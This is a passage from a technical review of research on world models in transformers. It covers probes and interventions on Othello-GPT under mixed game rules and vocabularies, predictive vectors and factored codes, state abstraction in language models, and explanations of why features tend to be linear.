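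where $P$ is the correct distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the model's and $U$ gives every move the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect model scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every model averaged at least 0.983, and mixing two games cost only about half a percentage point.

Linear probes with mine/theirs/empty labels could read the board in all the games. To find out whether a mixed model encodes two boards the same way, Chawla and colleagues trained separate probes for each game and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then repeated the comparison after rotating one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes alignment. Rotation preserves lengths and angles,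 so a close match afterwards means that the two boards have the same internal arrangement, even if the model encodes them along different directions.

| Probes compared | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
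| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random probes | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The random probes matter because a rotation can make even unrelated sets of vectors look similar, especially when it has only 192 probe directions (three for each square) to align in a space of 512 dimensions. DelFlank's score of 0.90 is well above chance, but by less than it would be if chance were zero. DelFlank may differ partly because its squares can become empty again, whereas in Classic "empty" can mean that nobody has played there.

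Similar directions don't have to play the same role in the model, so Chawla and colleagues ran interventions across games. They gave the model a sequence from one game and changed a square using a probe direction from the other. The model's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost as well as with a direction from the sequence's own game, even for Classic and DelFlank.

The DelFlank result is good evidence of a shared board, but not of an identical one, because an intervention can succeed with a partly mismatched direction. If a direction has the same length as the correct one and a cosine similarity of 0.67 with it, adding it moves the activations 67% as far along the correct direction as adding the correct direction would. The interventions also changed all eight layers at once, which Chawla and colleagues note may push the model harder than necessary.

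### Move lists that are legal in two games

Many sequences are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For these, the best prediction depends on how probable each game is given the moves so far. Since every legal move in a game is equally likely, the likelihood of a sequence falls with each extra choice the players had. If both games start out equally probable,

$$P(g \mid s) \propto \prod_k \frac{1}{|V_k(g)|}$$

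where $|V_k(g)|$ is the number of moves that game $g$ allowed at step $k$. Suppose the next move is legal in both games, but one game allowed four moves and the other eight. The first game is now twice as probable as the second. The ideal model then gives two thirds of its probability to the first game's legal moves and one third to the second's, and adds the two shares for any move that is legal in both.

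In the mixed model, the "empty" directions for the two games are nearly identical, because the same squares are empty in both. The "mine" and "theirs" directions for a square differ more between the two games when the square's contents would differ more often on an ambiguous sequence. How often the contents would differ accounts for 35% of the variation between squares at layer 5 and 95% by layer 8.

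The model also represents which game it is probably in. In the first four layers, probes for this do no better than a baseline given only the list of moves, but from layer 5 they reach about 90% accuracy. Chawla and colleagues traced the signal to the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP that follows it. The layer-4 MLP responds to squares on which the two games differ and hardly at all to the others.

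Steering these components along the directions that distinguish the two games changed which rules the model applied. Moves legal only in Classic normally received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering in the other cut it to 1%. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect. When the researchers disabled the components instead, the model still gave 96.4% of its probability to legal moves, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. The components therefore matter mainly in the few cases where the games conflict.

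The model handles Classic and DelFlank differently because DelFlank sequences that are also legal in Classic, called ambiguous sequences, soon become very rare. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to remain ambiguous at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On ambiguous sequences, DelFlank probes are only about 67% accurate at layer 5, while Classic probes are about 99% accurate. The model has mostly dropped the DelFlank board, even though the moves are still legal in that game, and keeping a second board up to date would improve predictions in almost no training games. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the probes' accuracy to 77.4%, but pushing them in layer 5 hardly affected the predicted moves.

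### One game in several vocabularies

In the Iago experiment, a rotation makes the model's Classic and Iago board representations nearly identical, though they are almost unrelated before it. To check that this wasn't just a property of the probes, Chawla and colleagues estimated a single rotation from pairs of activations for the same game written in both vocabularies. They then gave the model new Classic sequences and applied the rotation at one layer. When they did this at any of the first seven layers, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its score was −2.9, much worse than guessing. Scrambling the tokens thus changes the directions the model uses but hardly affects how the board is arranged within them.

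A model can also use the same directions for several vocabularies if they share some tokens. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, translated Othello games into artificial "languages", each with its own tokens for the moves, and trained one model on several languages at once. They trained a nonlinear probe on activations from one language and applied it to another without any rotation. For two languages with one token per move, the probe was 53% accurate on the other language, compared with about 96% for probes tested on their own language. Adding *anchor tokens*, which mean the same move in both languages, raised the 53% to 82% with one anchor and 97% with two.

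More complicated languages needed more anchors. When one language split moves into up to three tokens, or named the row and column separately, the probes reached 97% accuracy only with four anchors. When two languages had no tokens in common but each shared four anchors with a third, probes still transferred between them with 97% accuracy. With 20 languages and no anchors, the languages formed clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters.

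The near-zero similarity in Iago before rotation and the failed transfer in mOthello without anchors both show that a model can store the same kind of board in different directions for different vocabularies. Anchors make it more likely to use the same directions. Two languages on the web share many potential anchors, such as names and numerals. But even when a model uses the same directions for two languages, what it learns in one may not carry over to the other. When Hua and colleagues trained an aligned model further in one language, its predictions in the other did not improve. They did when the original training had mapped both languages to a common output vocabulary.

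In the same study, some probes predicted an almost perfect board with every colour reversed when applied to a language that splits moves into several tokens. Hua and colleagues counted these boards as correct, since they contain the same information. A shared player-relative board could explain the reversal. To recover black and white from such a board, a nonlinear probe has to combine "mine" and "theirs" with whose turn it is, so it can get every colour wrong at once if the languages encode the turn differently. But an absolute board would produce the same reversal if its black and white directions had swapped between languages, so the result doesn't show whether the board is player-relative or absolute.

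### Seven language models trained on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard used models that are closer to large language models, at least in architecture. They trained GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello moves, with and without earlier training on language. With the full set of random games, every version had an error rate below 0.1%. Error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves ahead.

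These results show that the architectures can learn Othello from Othello games, but not that web text teaches anything similar, because the versions without language training did just as well. With less data, earlier language training often made things worse. After training on 200,000 random games, LLaMA-2 had an error of 33.4% with language training and 16.9% without it. Language training sometimes helped, as with Mistral on the full championship set, where it lowered the error from 4.2% to 3.3%. A test of what web text teaches would need to give a web-trained model a game in its prompt and look for a representation of the board, without first training the model on Othello.

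Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the models' representations with each other and found cosine similarities from about 69% to 97%. They interpret this as strong evidence that different models learn the same board. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and their error rates on random games ranged from 24% to 38%. The representations also came from the last layer, where two models that make similar predictions could look alike even if they encoded the board differently. The study did not compare colour labels with mine/theirs labels, so it provides no evidence about which of the two frames the models use.

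### What the mixtures left constant

Mixing games had no visible effect on the player-relative frame. In MetaOthello, linear mine/theirs probes worked for every variant, in both single-game and mixed models. The training data did affect which directions encoded the board and how much of each board the model represented. Chawla and colleagues did not train black/white probes for comparison, so the mixed models could also represent the board in terms of black and white.

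The result is less surprising given that all the variants treat the two players alike. In Classic and NoMidFlip, a player has to flank the opponent, and in DelFlank a player has to move next to a disc of their own. In each case the relative board still determines the legal moves, so none of the mixtures favored a different frame.

An absolute board would lose its main disadvantage in a game where black and white had different rules for which moves are legal. For example, black could follow Classic's rule and white DelFlank's. The model would then need separate detectors for black's and white's moves whether its board was absolute or relative. It might keep a relative board and add a signal for whose rules apply, much as the Classic–NoMidFlip model adds a signal for the game, or it might encode colours directly. If the players' rules differed only in how captures work, the model could still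 read the legal moves from the relative board alone.

Language models also learn many more tasks than these toy models do. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, with one architecture and one training run per model. The clusters in mOthello suggest that a model trained on many tasks may share a code within some groups of tasks and not others. Web text also mixes its tasks very unevenly. If the DelFlank result also holds for language models, they may not keep a separate world state for a rare interpretation of a text when a common one predicts nearly as well.

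## How next-token prediction decides which parts of the world are kept

The model that Chawla and colleagues trained on Classic and DelFlank mostly dropped the DelFlank board where keeping it would rarely have improved its predictions. In general, to predict as well as possible, a model needs to keep only the differences between earlier sequences that change what is likely to come next.

If two random games of Othello reach the same board with the same player to move, any given continuation is as likely in one as in the other, so an ideal predictor can discard the order of the earlier moves. It can also discard which player is black, because the rules treat both colours alike. In games between people, the order of the moves can still help prediction, because it contains clues to how strong the players are.

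### The predictive vector

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, make the principle exact. They treat a sequence of tokens as the output of a hidden process, and define the *predictive vector* as the information in the past that bears on the future, written as a vector. The simplest case is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Here the predictive vector lists the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far:

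$$\eta(x_1,\dots,x_\ell) = \frac{\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}}{\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

The row vector $\eta_0$ holds the starting probabilities. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries, so dividing by this total makes the probabilities sum to 1.

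Take a machine with two hidden states, A and B, that emits 0 or 1. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each token, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The two matrices are

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both states are equally likely at the start and the first token is 1, multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives $(0.37, 0.13)$. Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives $(0.74, 0.26)$. Further tokens work the same way:

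| Tokens so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order. The order matters because the more recent token is better evidence of the current state.

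Other differences don't matter for prediction at all, even when they are easy to infer from the sequence. Suppose the machine also prints each token in red or blue at random. There are now 16 possible pasts of two tokens, but still only four predictive vectors, so a model can ignore the color. Or suppose the machine picks its next state at random after every token, with equal chances. A 1 is still good evidence that the machine was just in state A, but the vector is always $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the old state has no effect on the next token.

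Trained transformers encode such probabilities. When a process has three hidden states, the possible predictive vectors lie in a triangle, and for some processes they form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, trained a transformer on such a process and found the predicted fractal in a two-dimensional linear projection of its final activations.

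The predictive vector covers the whole future, but the training loss at each position scores only the next token. This makes no difference for the two-state machine, because the probability that the next token is 1 equals $0.2 + 0.6\,P(A)$, so each probability determines the other. The synthetic processes of Shai and colleagues have the same property. The gap matters for Othello, where two boards can allow the same moves now but different moves later. The loss rewards a transformer for encoding that difference only if later positions can use it through attention.

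### One joint code or several separate ones

A world usually has many parts, and a model could encode them jointly or separately. Two independent two-state machines have four joint states, and specifying their probabilities takes three numbers because the four must sum to one. If the model instead encodes the probability that each machine is in its first state, it needs only two numbers and can multiply to get the joint probabilities. For $N$ independent processes with three hidden states each, the joint code needs $3^N - 1$ dimensions and the separate, or *factored*, code needs $2N$, so the saving grows quickly with $N$.

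Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn a joint code or a factored one. They ran five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. A token's identity gave no sign that it combined several outputs. The joint code would need 242 dimensions and the factored code 10. The main model had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but they also trained models with 480.

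The researchers measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. This figure began at about 100 and settled at 11, whereas the joint code would have needed 135. The wider models also favoured the factored code, so lack of space doesn't explain the result. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimension counts for the five processes added up to 14. Together the processes spanned 12 dimensions, so they shared few directions.

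Both codes allow perfect prediction here, so the loss alone doesn't explain the choice either. The output layer may be part of the reason, though the study does not test this. It adds up contributions to each token's score, and the softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, which suits separate contributions from independent processes.

The factored code loses information when a token makes the unknown states of different processes depend on each other. Imagine two machines, each equally likely to be in state A or B, and a token that reports both states. Half the time, a faulty channel replaces the report with a random one. If the report is "A, A", the joint probabilities are 0.625 for A, A and 0.125 for each other combination. Each machine, taken separately, is in state A with probability 0.75. A factored code stores only these two numbers, and their product gives A, A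 a probability of 0.5625, which is too low. The code has lost the fact that the report was either right about both machines or uninformative about both.

Shai and colleagues used the same kind of noise and varied how often the channel replaced the token. At every noise level, the models' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made the predictions worse than they could have been. With little noise, the representations stayed at that size. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the missing information. The researchers see this as a built-in preference for factoring. Another possible explanation is that training picks up the largest and simplest gains first, and that most of those come from the separate processes. Recurrent networks, which don't use attention, showed a similar but less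 consistent tendency.

Othello-GPT's square-by-square board is also a factored code. Whether a disc flips depends on the discs around it, but the list of moves determines the whole board, so knowing each square separately is the same as knowing them all jointly. With the mixed-game models, there was uncertainty about the board, because many squares could differ together depending on which rules applied. A separate signal for the game, like the one Chawla and colleagues found, captures this dependence between squares.

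### Legal moves before the full board

If prediction decides what a model encodes, the model should encode less of the board towards the end of a game. When only one square is empty, the model only has to predict whether that square is playable, even though the full board state includes the colours of 63 discs. Even the predictive vector for the whole future shrinks as fewer moves remain.

This fits Othello-GPT's behaviour from about move 30, when the right legal moves sometimes emerge in an earlier layer than the full board. But getting all 64 squares right is a strict requirement. A probe that is 99% accurate on each square, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only 53% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, requiring either 90% of the squares to be correct or only the squares that make each legal move playable. Under both standards, the moves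 still emerged before the board late in the game.

The second standard is more informative. If the model left out irrelevant squares and worked out the legal moves from the rest, it should have got the relevant squares right before the moves. It seems to have another way to find legal moves, perhaps from cruder facts such as whether an empty square is at the edge or has certain discs around it. It may make a rough guess in the early layers and correct it in later ones using its representation of the board, which would explain why editing that representation still changes its late-game predictions.

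### What Othello models carry over to new tasks

A model's behaviour on new tasks can also show which positions it treats as alike. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, so all move sequences leading to the same board had the same label. They made 100 small datasets with different random labels, trained a separate copy of the model further on each, and compared each copy's answers on other sequences. A model that relied on the board would give the same answer for two sequences leading to the same board, and would often give different answers for different boards.

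On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve the first score and lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model grouped boards by their legal next moves. They split pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, and four other architectures showed a gap in the same direction. We would expect this gap if training on next moves had blurred differences that don't affect the next move.

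However, this grouping explains very little of the poor overall score. The overall score was 0.624 and the score for boards with different legal moves was 0.625, which implies that pairs with the same legal moves made up at most about 1% of the total. The model also failed to separate many boards with different legal moves, and that failure must have another cause.

The test also covered only a small part of the game, using 210 ten-move openings that play the same moves in different orders and reach the same board. A model therefore couldn't score well just by tracking which squares had been played, but the test left out later positions, where Nanda and colleagues saw the model work out the moves before the board.

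The same study also found that the models do retain useful information about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves judged whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the board itself, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.

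### Full states and goals in language models

In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) argue that Othello is a poor setting for distinguishing a general world model from knowledge of what the task requires. They say one can recover most of the board from the legal moves, so a model with either could yield an accurate probe. Recovering most of the board this way can't work for the last few moves, when there are many discs and few empty squares, but it may roughly work earlier.

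They designed a text task in which the full world state differs clearly from the part that a good plan depends on. An agent in a row of containers must rearrange objects to match a target. It can step left or right, pick up an object or put one down. The prompt describes the initial and desired situations and sometimes the actions taken so far. In one example, a crown starts in the last basket and must end there, so no good plan depends on its location, even though that location is part of the world state.

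The study borrows levels of *state abstraction* from reinforcement learning. An abstraction treats some states as the same, and its name indicates what the ignored differences are irrelevant to:

| Level | Two states count as the same if | What it keeps in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | every fact matches | everything, including the containers' names |
| World-irrelevant | every action has the same reward and the same consequences | everything except the names |
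| $Q^*$-irrelevant | every action is equally good for reaching the target | the agent's position, held and nearby objects, remaining stops, next object |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevant | the best next action is the same | the next object and where it is |

Li, Cao and Cheung then trained small nonlinear probes on the activations from which several open language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, choose their next action. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached the target in 3% of cases with only examples in the prompt, and in 88% after further training on the task.

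This training mainly strengthened the models' encoding of facts that matter for the goal. On a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect recovery), scores for the agent's position, the remaining stops and the direction of the next object rose by roughly 40 to 70 points, while scores for the containers' contents and names changed by less than 5. When the researchers changed the task so that a previously irrelevant fact affected the goal, the trained models began to encode that fact as well.

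The missing facts were still available elsewhere in the model. A probe could recover an object's container almost perfectly from the activations at the words for that object, with a score of about 96, but the model had not copied this information to the position where it chose an action. By contrast, a probe for whether an object was near the agent scored 42 from the object's own words and 92 once it also had the activations at the decision point. The model apparently combined the object's location with the agent's position and kept only the result. How much of the world a probe can recover therefore depends heavily on which token positions it reads.

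The trained models' activations still contained some information about container names, which were useless for the task. They scored 15 to 20 on these names, compared with 43 for the largest Phi-3 model without any training on the task. Because the training examples directly rewarded the best next action, the clearest results concern models with one well-defined goal. Broad pretraining provides no such goal, although the more capable pretrained models also encoded goal-relevant facts more strongly than the rest of the state.

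### Changes of state

Othello-GPT encodes some changes to the board as well as the board itself. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 97%, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the model predicted moves as if the flip had not happened, with 0.49 errors per case compared with 1.69 without the edit.

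A model that has computed the current board can find the legal moves without knowing which discs just flipped. The flips are probably an intermediate step in computing the board. A model may therefore encode facts that an ideal predictor could discard, because they help it compute the facts it needs.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the model's activations also reflect illegal changes. They replaced a single move in a legal game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the layer-5 activations at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). They also distinguished legal moves and three types of violation (an occupied square, no flanked disc, the wrong player's turn) with 78% accuracy (chance is 25%).

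They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activations move from one position to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $z_t$ is the layer-5 residual stream at move $t$. It flags a move if the steps from that point on are unusually short compared with the steps before it. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector gives the illegal move the higher score 68% of the time. The figure rises to about 75% when a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, first processes the activations.

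The probes may be picking up side effects of illegal moves rather than a feature for legality. Such a feature would conflict with the principle, because the training games contain no illegal moves and so it could never have improved a prediction. Every legal move flips at least one disc, so the missing flips in a move that flanks nothing could leave a trace that a probe can learn. They could also make the activations change less. Consistent with this, the detector works best on moves that flank nothing, at 76%, and worse on moves to occupied squares, at 60%. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the legality directions, so their results don't show that the model uses them.

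### What web text rewards

Far more kinds of fact help predict web text than help predict game moves, but each one helps only rarely. If a fact matters for one token in 10,000 and knowing it saves one bit of prediction error there, it lowers the average error by 0.0001 bits per token. A model with limited capacity can't encode every such fact, so we should expect it to represent only part of the world state. This reduction alone doesn't determine which facts the model keeps, because that also depends on how hard each fact is to compute and what else could use the same capacity.

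Attention also reduces the need to carry a full state forward. If a story mentions a blue bag and the colour matters 300 words later, the model can look back at the word "blue" instead of encoding the colour at every position in between, as long as the passage is within its context. Looking back is less useful when no single earlier word contains the answer, as with an Othello disc that has flipped several times or an object that has changed hands repeatedly.

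Shai and colleagues expect frontier models to be under extreme pressure to factor, because a joint code for so many parts of the world could never fit. But they tested only small transformers on synthetic data, so the prediction needs separate evidence from web-trained models such as Google's Gemma. Unknown facts in text are also often correlated. If a narrator may be lying, for example, our doubts about the narrator's claims should rise and fall together. A code with a separate probability for each claim would miss this correlation, unless the model also encoded whether the narrator is honest.

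## Why features tend to be linear, and what a linear probe can show

Othello-GPT represents the contents of each square with their own directions in the residual stream. A nonlinear code could hold the same board, and a later layer could in principle decode it. Researchers have also found directions in language models for many features, including sentiment, truthfulness and political perspective. They call the idea that models represent features as directions the *linear representation hypothesis*.

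### Reading, steering and adding

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In the strong version, every feature that a network uses has a linear representation. Counterexamples such as the circular codes that some language models use for days of the week refute this. In the weak version, some features have one. No experiment can refute that, because this version allows for features without a linear representation.

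Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, and naming the model, the location in the model and the set of inputs. The feature has a linear representation there if some weights $W$ and bias $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. Take the later layers of Othello-GPT, random games and a tolerated error rate of 1%. The claim is then true, on average over the squares, for the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and false for "black", "white" and "empty".

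This formula covers only reading a feature out. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish readout from two other claims. One is that adding a fixed vector to the activations, called steering, changes the feature. The other is that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

A model with two dimensions and two features is enough to see the difference. Suppose the features have values $p$ and $q$, and the model writes $p$ along $(1, 0)$ and $q$ along $(1, 1)$:

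$$h = p\,(1, 0) + q\,(1, 1) = (p + q,\; q)$$

The features combine by addition. The dot product of $h$ with $(1, -1)$ gives the value of $p$, since $p + q - q = p$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to $h$ raises $p by 1$ and leaves $q$ unchanged, whereas adding the readout vector $(1, -1)$ raises $p$ by 2 and lowers $q$ by 1. The vector that reads $p$ and the vector that changes only $p$ point the same way only if the two features' directions are perpendicular.

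Researchers often use the same vector to read a feature from a model's activations and to steer the model, which assumes particular lengths and angles in activation space. In new coordinates $h' = Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a readout vector $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. At the output, a model's predictions don't determine the right lengths and angles. The output layer scores each token by the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the context vectors by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. The cosine similarities between features generally do change.

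The same paper also uses a stricter definition of steering, which comes from Park, Choe and Veitch. Adding the vector must leave unrelated concepts alone. For an unrelated concept $z$ and any strength $\alpha$,

$$\Pr(z \mid h + \alpha v) = \Pr(z \mid h)$$

In the two-feature example, $(1, 0)$ meets this condition for $q$ and $(1, -1)$ doesn't.

Othello-GPT comes close to satisfying all three claims. Linear probes can read the board from the model's activations, and Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding the probes' directions, so any side effects on other squares were too small to disturb many legal moves. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested addition by summing the edits for several squares, and the model's moves matched the edited board with almost no errors. But they tried ten strengths for each edit on every test position, which makes a good match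 easier to find.

### Matrix multiplication inside the network

One proposed reason features tend to be linear is that neurons in any later layer can respond directly to a feature that has its own direction. Every attention head and MLP starts by multiplying the residual stream by a weight matrix, so each MLP neuron receives a weighted sum, $w \cdot x + b$, before it applies its nonlinearity. If a feature is present only in a nonlinear form, some component has to decode it first, which takes neurons and at least part of a layer.

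The computation needed to decode a nonlinear feature grows with the number of components that use it. In Othello-GPT, hundreds of neurons in a single layer respond to who owns particular discs, so decoding ownership separately for each neuron would waste a lot of computation. Attention heads and MLPs also add their outputs to the residual stream, which suits a code in which features combine by addition.

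This argument gives a reason to expect linear codes, but it doesn't prove that training produces them. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend to use information that takes little computation to retrieve as largely speculative. The argument is also weaker for features that only one component uses, since a convenient format matters less for them. And attention heads can multiply two signals, so they can use some information that a weighted sum can't extract.

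### The output layer and gradient descent

A second explanation starts from the end of the network. Let $f(x)$ be the final vector for a context $x$ and $g(y)$ the output layer's vector for a token $y$. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

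The log-odds of any two tokens are therefore a linear readout of the final vector. This holds even for unrelated tokens such as "king" and "teapot", so it does not explain why different pairs that express the same contrast should share a direction, with "queen" minus "king" parallel to "woman" minus "man".

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simplified model of text. A set of yes/no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", underlies every token. The context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but not "female". In this model, every combination of concepts also has its own token, so the next token reveals the value of every concept.

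Their first theorem assumes that the model has learned the same odds of "female" against "male" for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender, in every context that leaves gender open. Write $\Delta$ for "queen" minus "king" and $\Delta'$ for "woman" minus "man". By the formula above, $f(x)\cdot\Delta$ and $f(x)\cdot\Delta'$ equal the same constant, so

$$f(x)\cdot(\Delta - \Delta') = 0$$

for all these contexts. The two differences must be identical, apart from any part that is perpendicular to every one of the context vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. In real text it often fails, since a sentence about a medieval army makes a man likelier without settling the matter.

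Their second result doesn't need equal odds and relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. It covers a simplified part of training in which the contexts settle one concept and nothing else. Let $f_1$ be the vector for the context in which the concept is true and $f_0$ the vector for the context in which it is false, and keep both fixed. For a pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, with difference $\Delta$, the loss is

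$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}$$

The loss falls as $\Delta\cdot f_1$ becomes more positive and $\Delta\cdot f_0$ more negative, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps making $\Delta$ longer. Every update is a combination of $f_1$ and $f_0$, and every pair of tokens has the same loss. As the differences grow, their random starting values matter less, and they all approach the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a suitable step size in the limit of infinitely long training. They require $f_1$ and $f_0$ to differ, but the argument holds only if they also differ in direction, because otherwise $\Delta\cdot f_1$ and $\Delta\cdot f_0$ could not have opposite signs.

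Another theorem covers the case where the context vectors are trained too. If all the vectors start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, the token differences also line up with the difference between the context vectors. Steering and readout then use the same direction, which the output layer alone doesn't guarantee.

Simulations suggest that linearity also arises when the theorems' conditions don't hold. Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of three to seven concepts, where the equal-odds condition usually fails. Differences for the same concept still had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, both among tokens and among contexts. Linearity was also robust when they left out some contexts or combinations of concepts, and still reasonable when they used fewer dimensions.

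They then tested Meta's LLaMA-2 on passages from books in two languages. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of a passage matched the corresponding differences between tokens better than it matched those for unrelated concepts. The similarities were much lower than in the simulations, as one would expect if real text only partly fits the assumptions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of linearity that doesn't involve gradient descent. In *All or None*, they prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all next-token predictors with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, training can affect linearity only by changing the model's predictions, so the cause of a linear property would lie in the probabilities the model has learned.

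The theory of Jiang and colleagues has two gaps when applied to world models. It covers only the final layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues point out, whereas experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear codes in middle layers. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem. The theory also concerns only concepts that can be read off the next token. An Othello token names a square but doesn't show who owns the other discs, and the next word of a story rarely shows where every character is. For such facts, the more relevant explanation is that later layers need to read them, although it has no comparable proof.

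### How often a fact appears in the training data

Neither explanation predicts which features of a real language model will be linear. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an answer in the training data. They studied factual relations between a subject and an object, such as "plays the instrument", which connects Miles Davis to the trumpet.

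A relation is linear in their sense if a single map takes the model's vector for any subject to its vector for the right object:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's name in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the object. To find $W$, the researchers measured how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$ for eight examples and averaged the results. $W$ approximates everything the model does between $s$ and $o$, including many nonlinear layers. This claim is about how the model gets from one vector to another, not about whether a feature has a direction.

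They scored each relation by using the map to edit vectors and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, editing the vector for Miles Davis should make the model name another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. They call the share of successful edits *causality* and treat a relation that scores above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

To measure frequency, the researchers counted how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. For OLMo, a family of open models with public training data, they reconstructed the batches of text in the order the model received them, and counted a pair if both names appeared in the same training sequence. They searched for about 10,000 names in roughly two trillion tokens, across eight stages of training. They lacked such batches for GPT-J, an older open model, so they counted pairs within whole documents, which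 gives slightly higher numbers.

Causality rose with the average number of co-occurrences, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with the frequency of the subject or object alone were weaker, at 0.66 and 0.59. Above a certain average, relations were consistently linear:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
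| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

Even after only 41 billion tokens of training, a relation that had passed the threshold was very likely to be linear. This makes it less likely that frequency is just a proxy for the length of training. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

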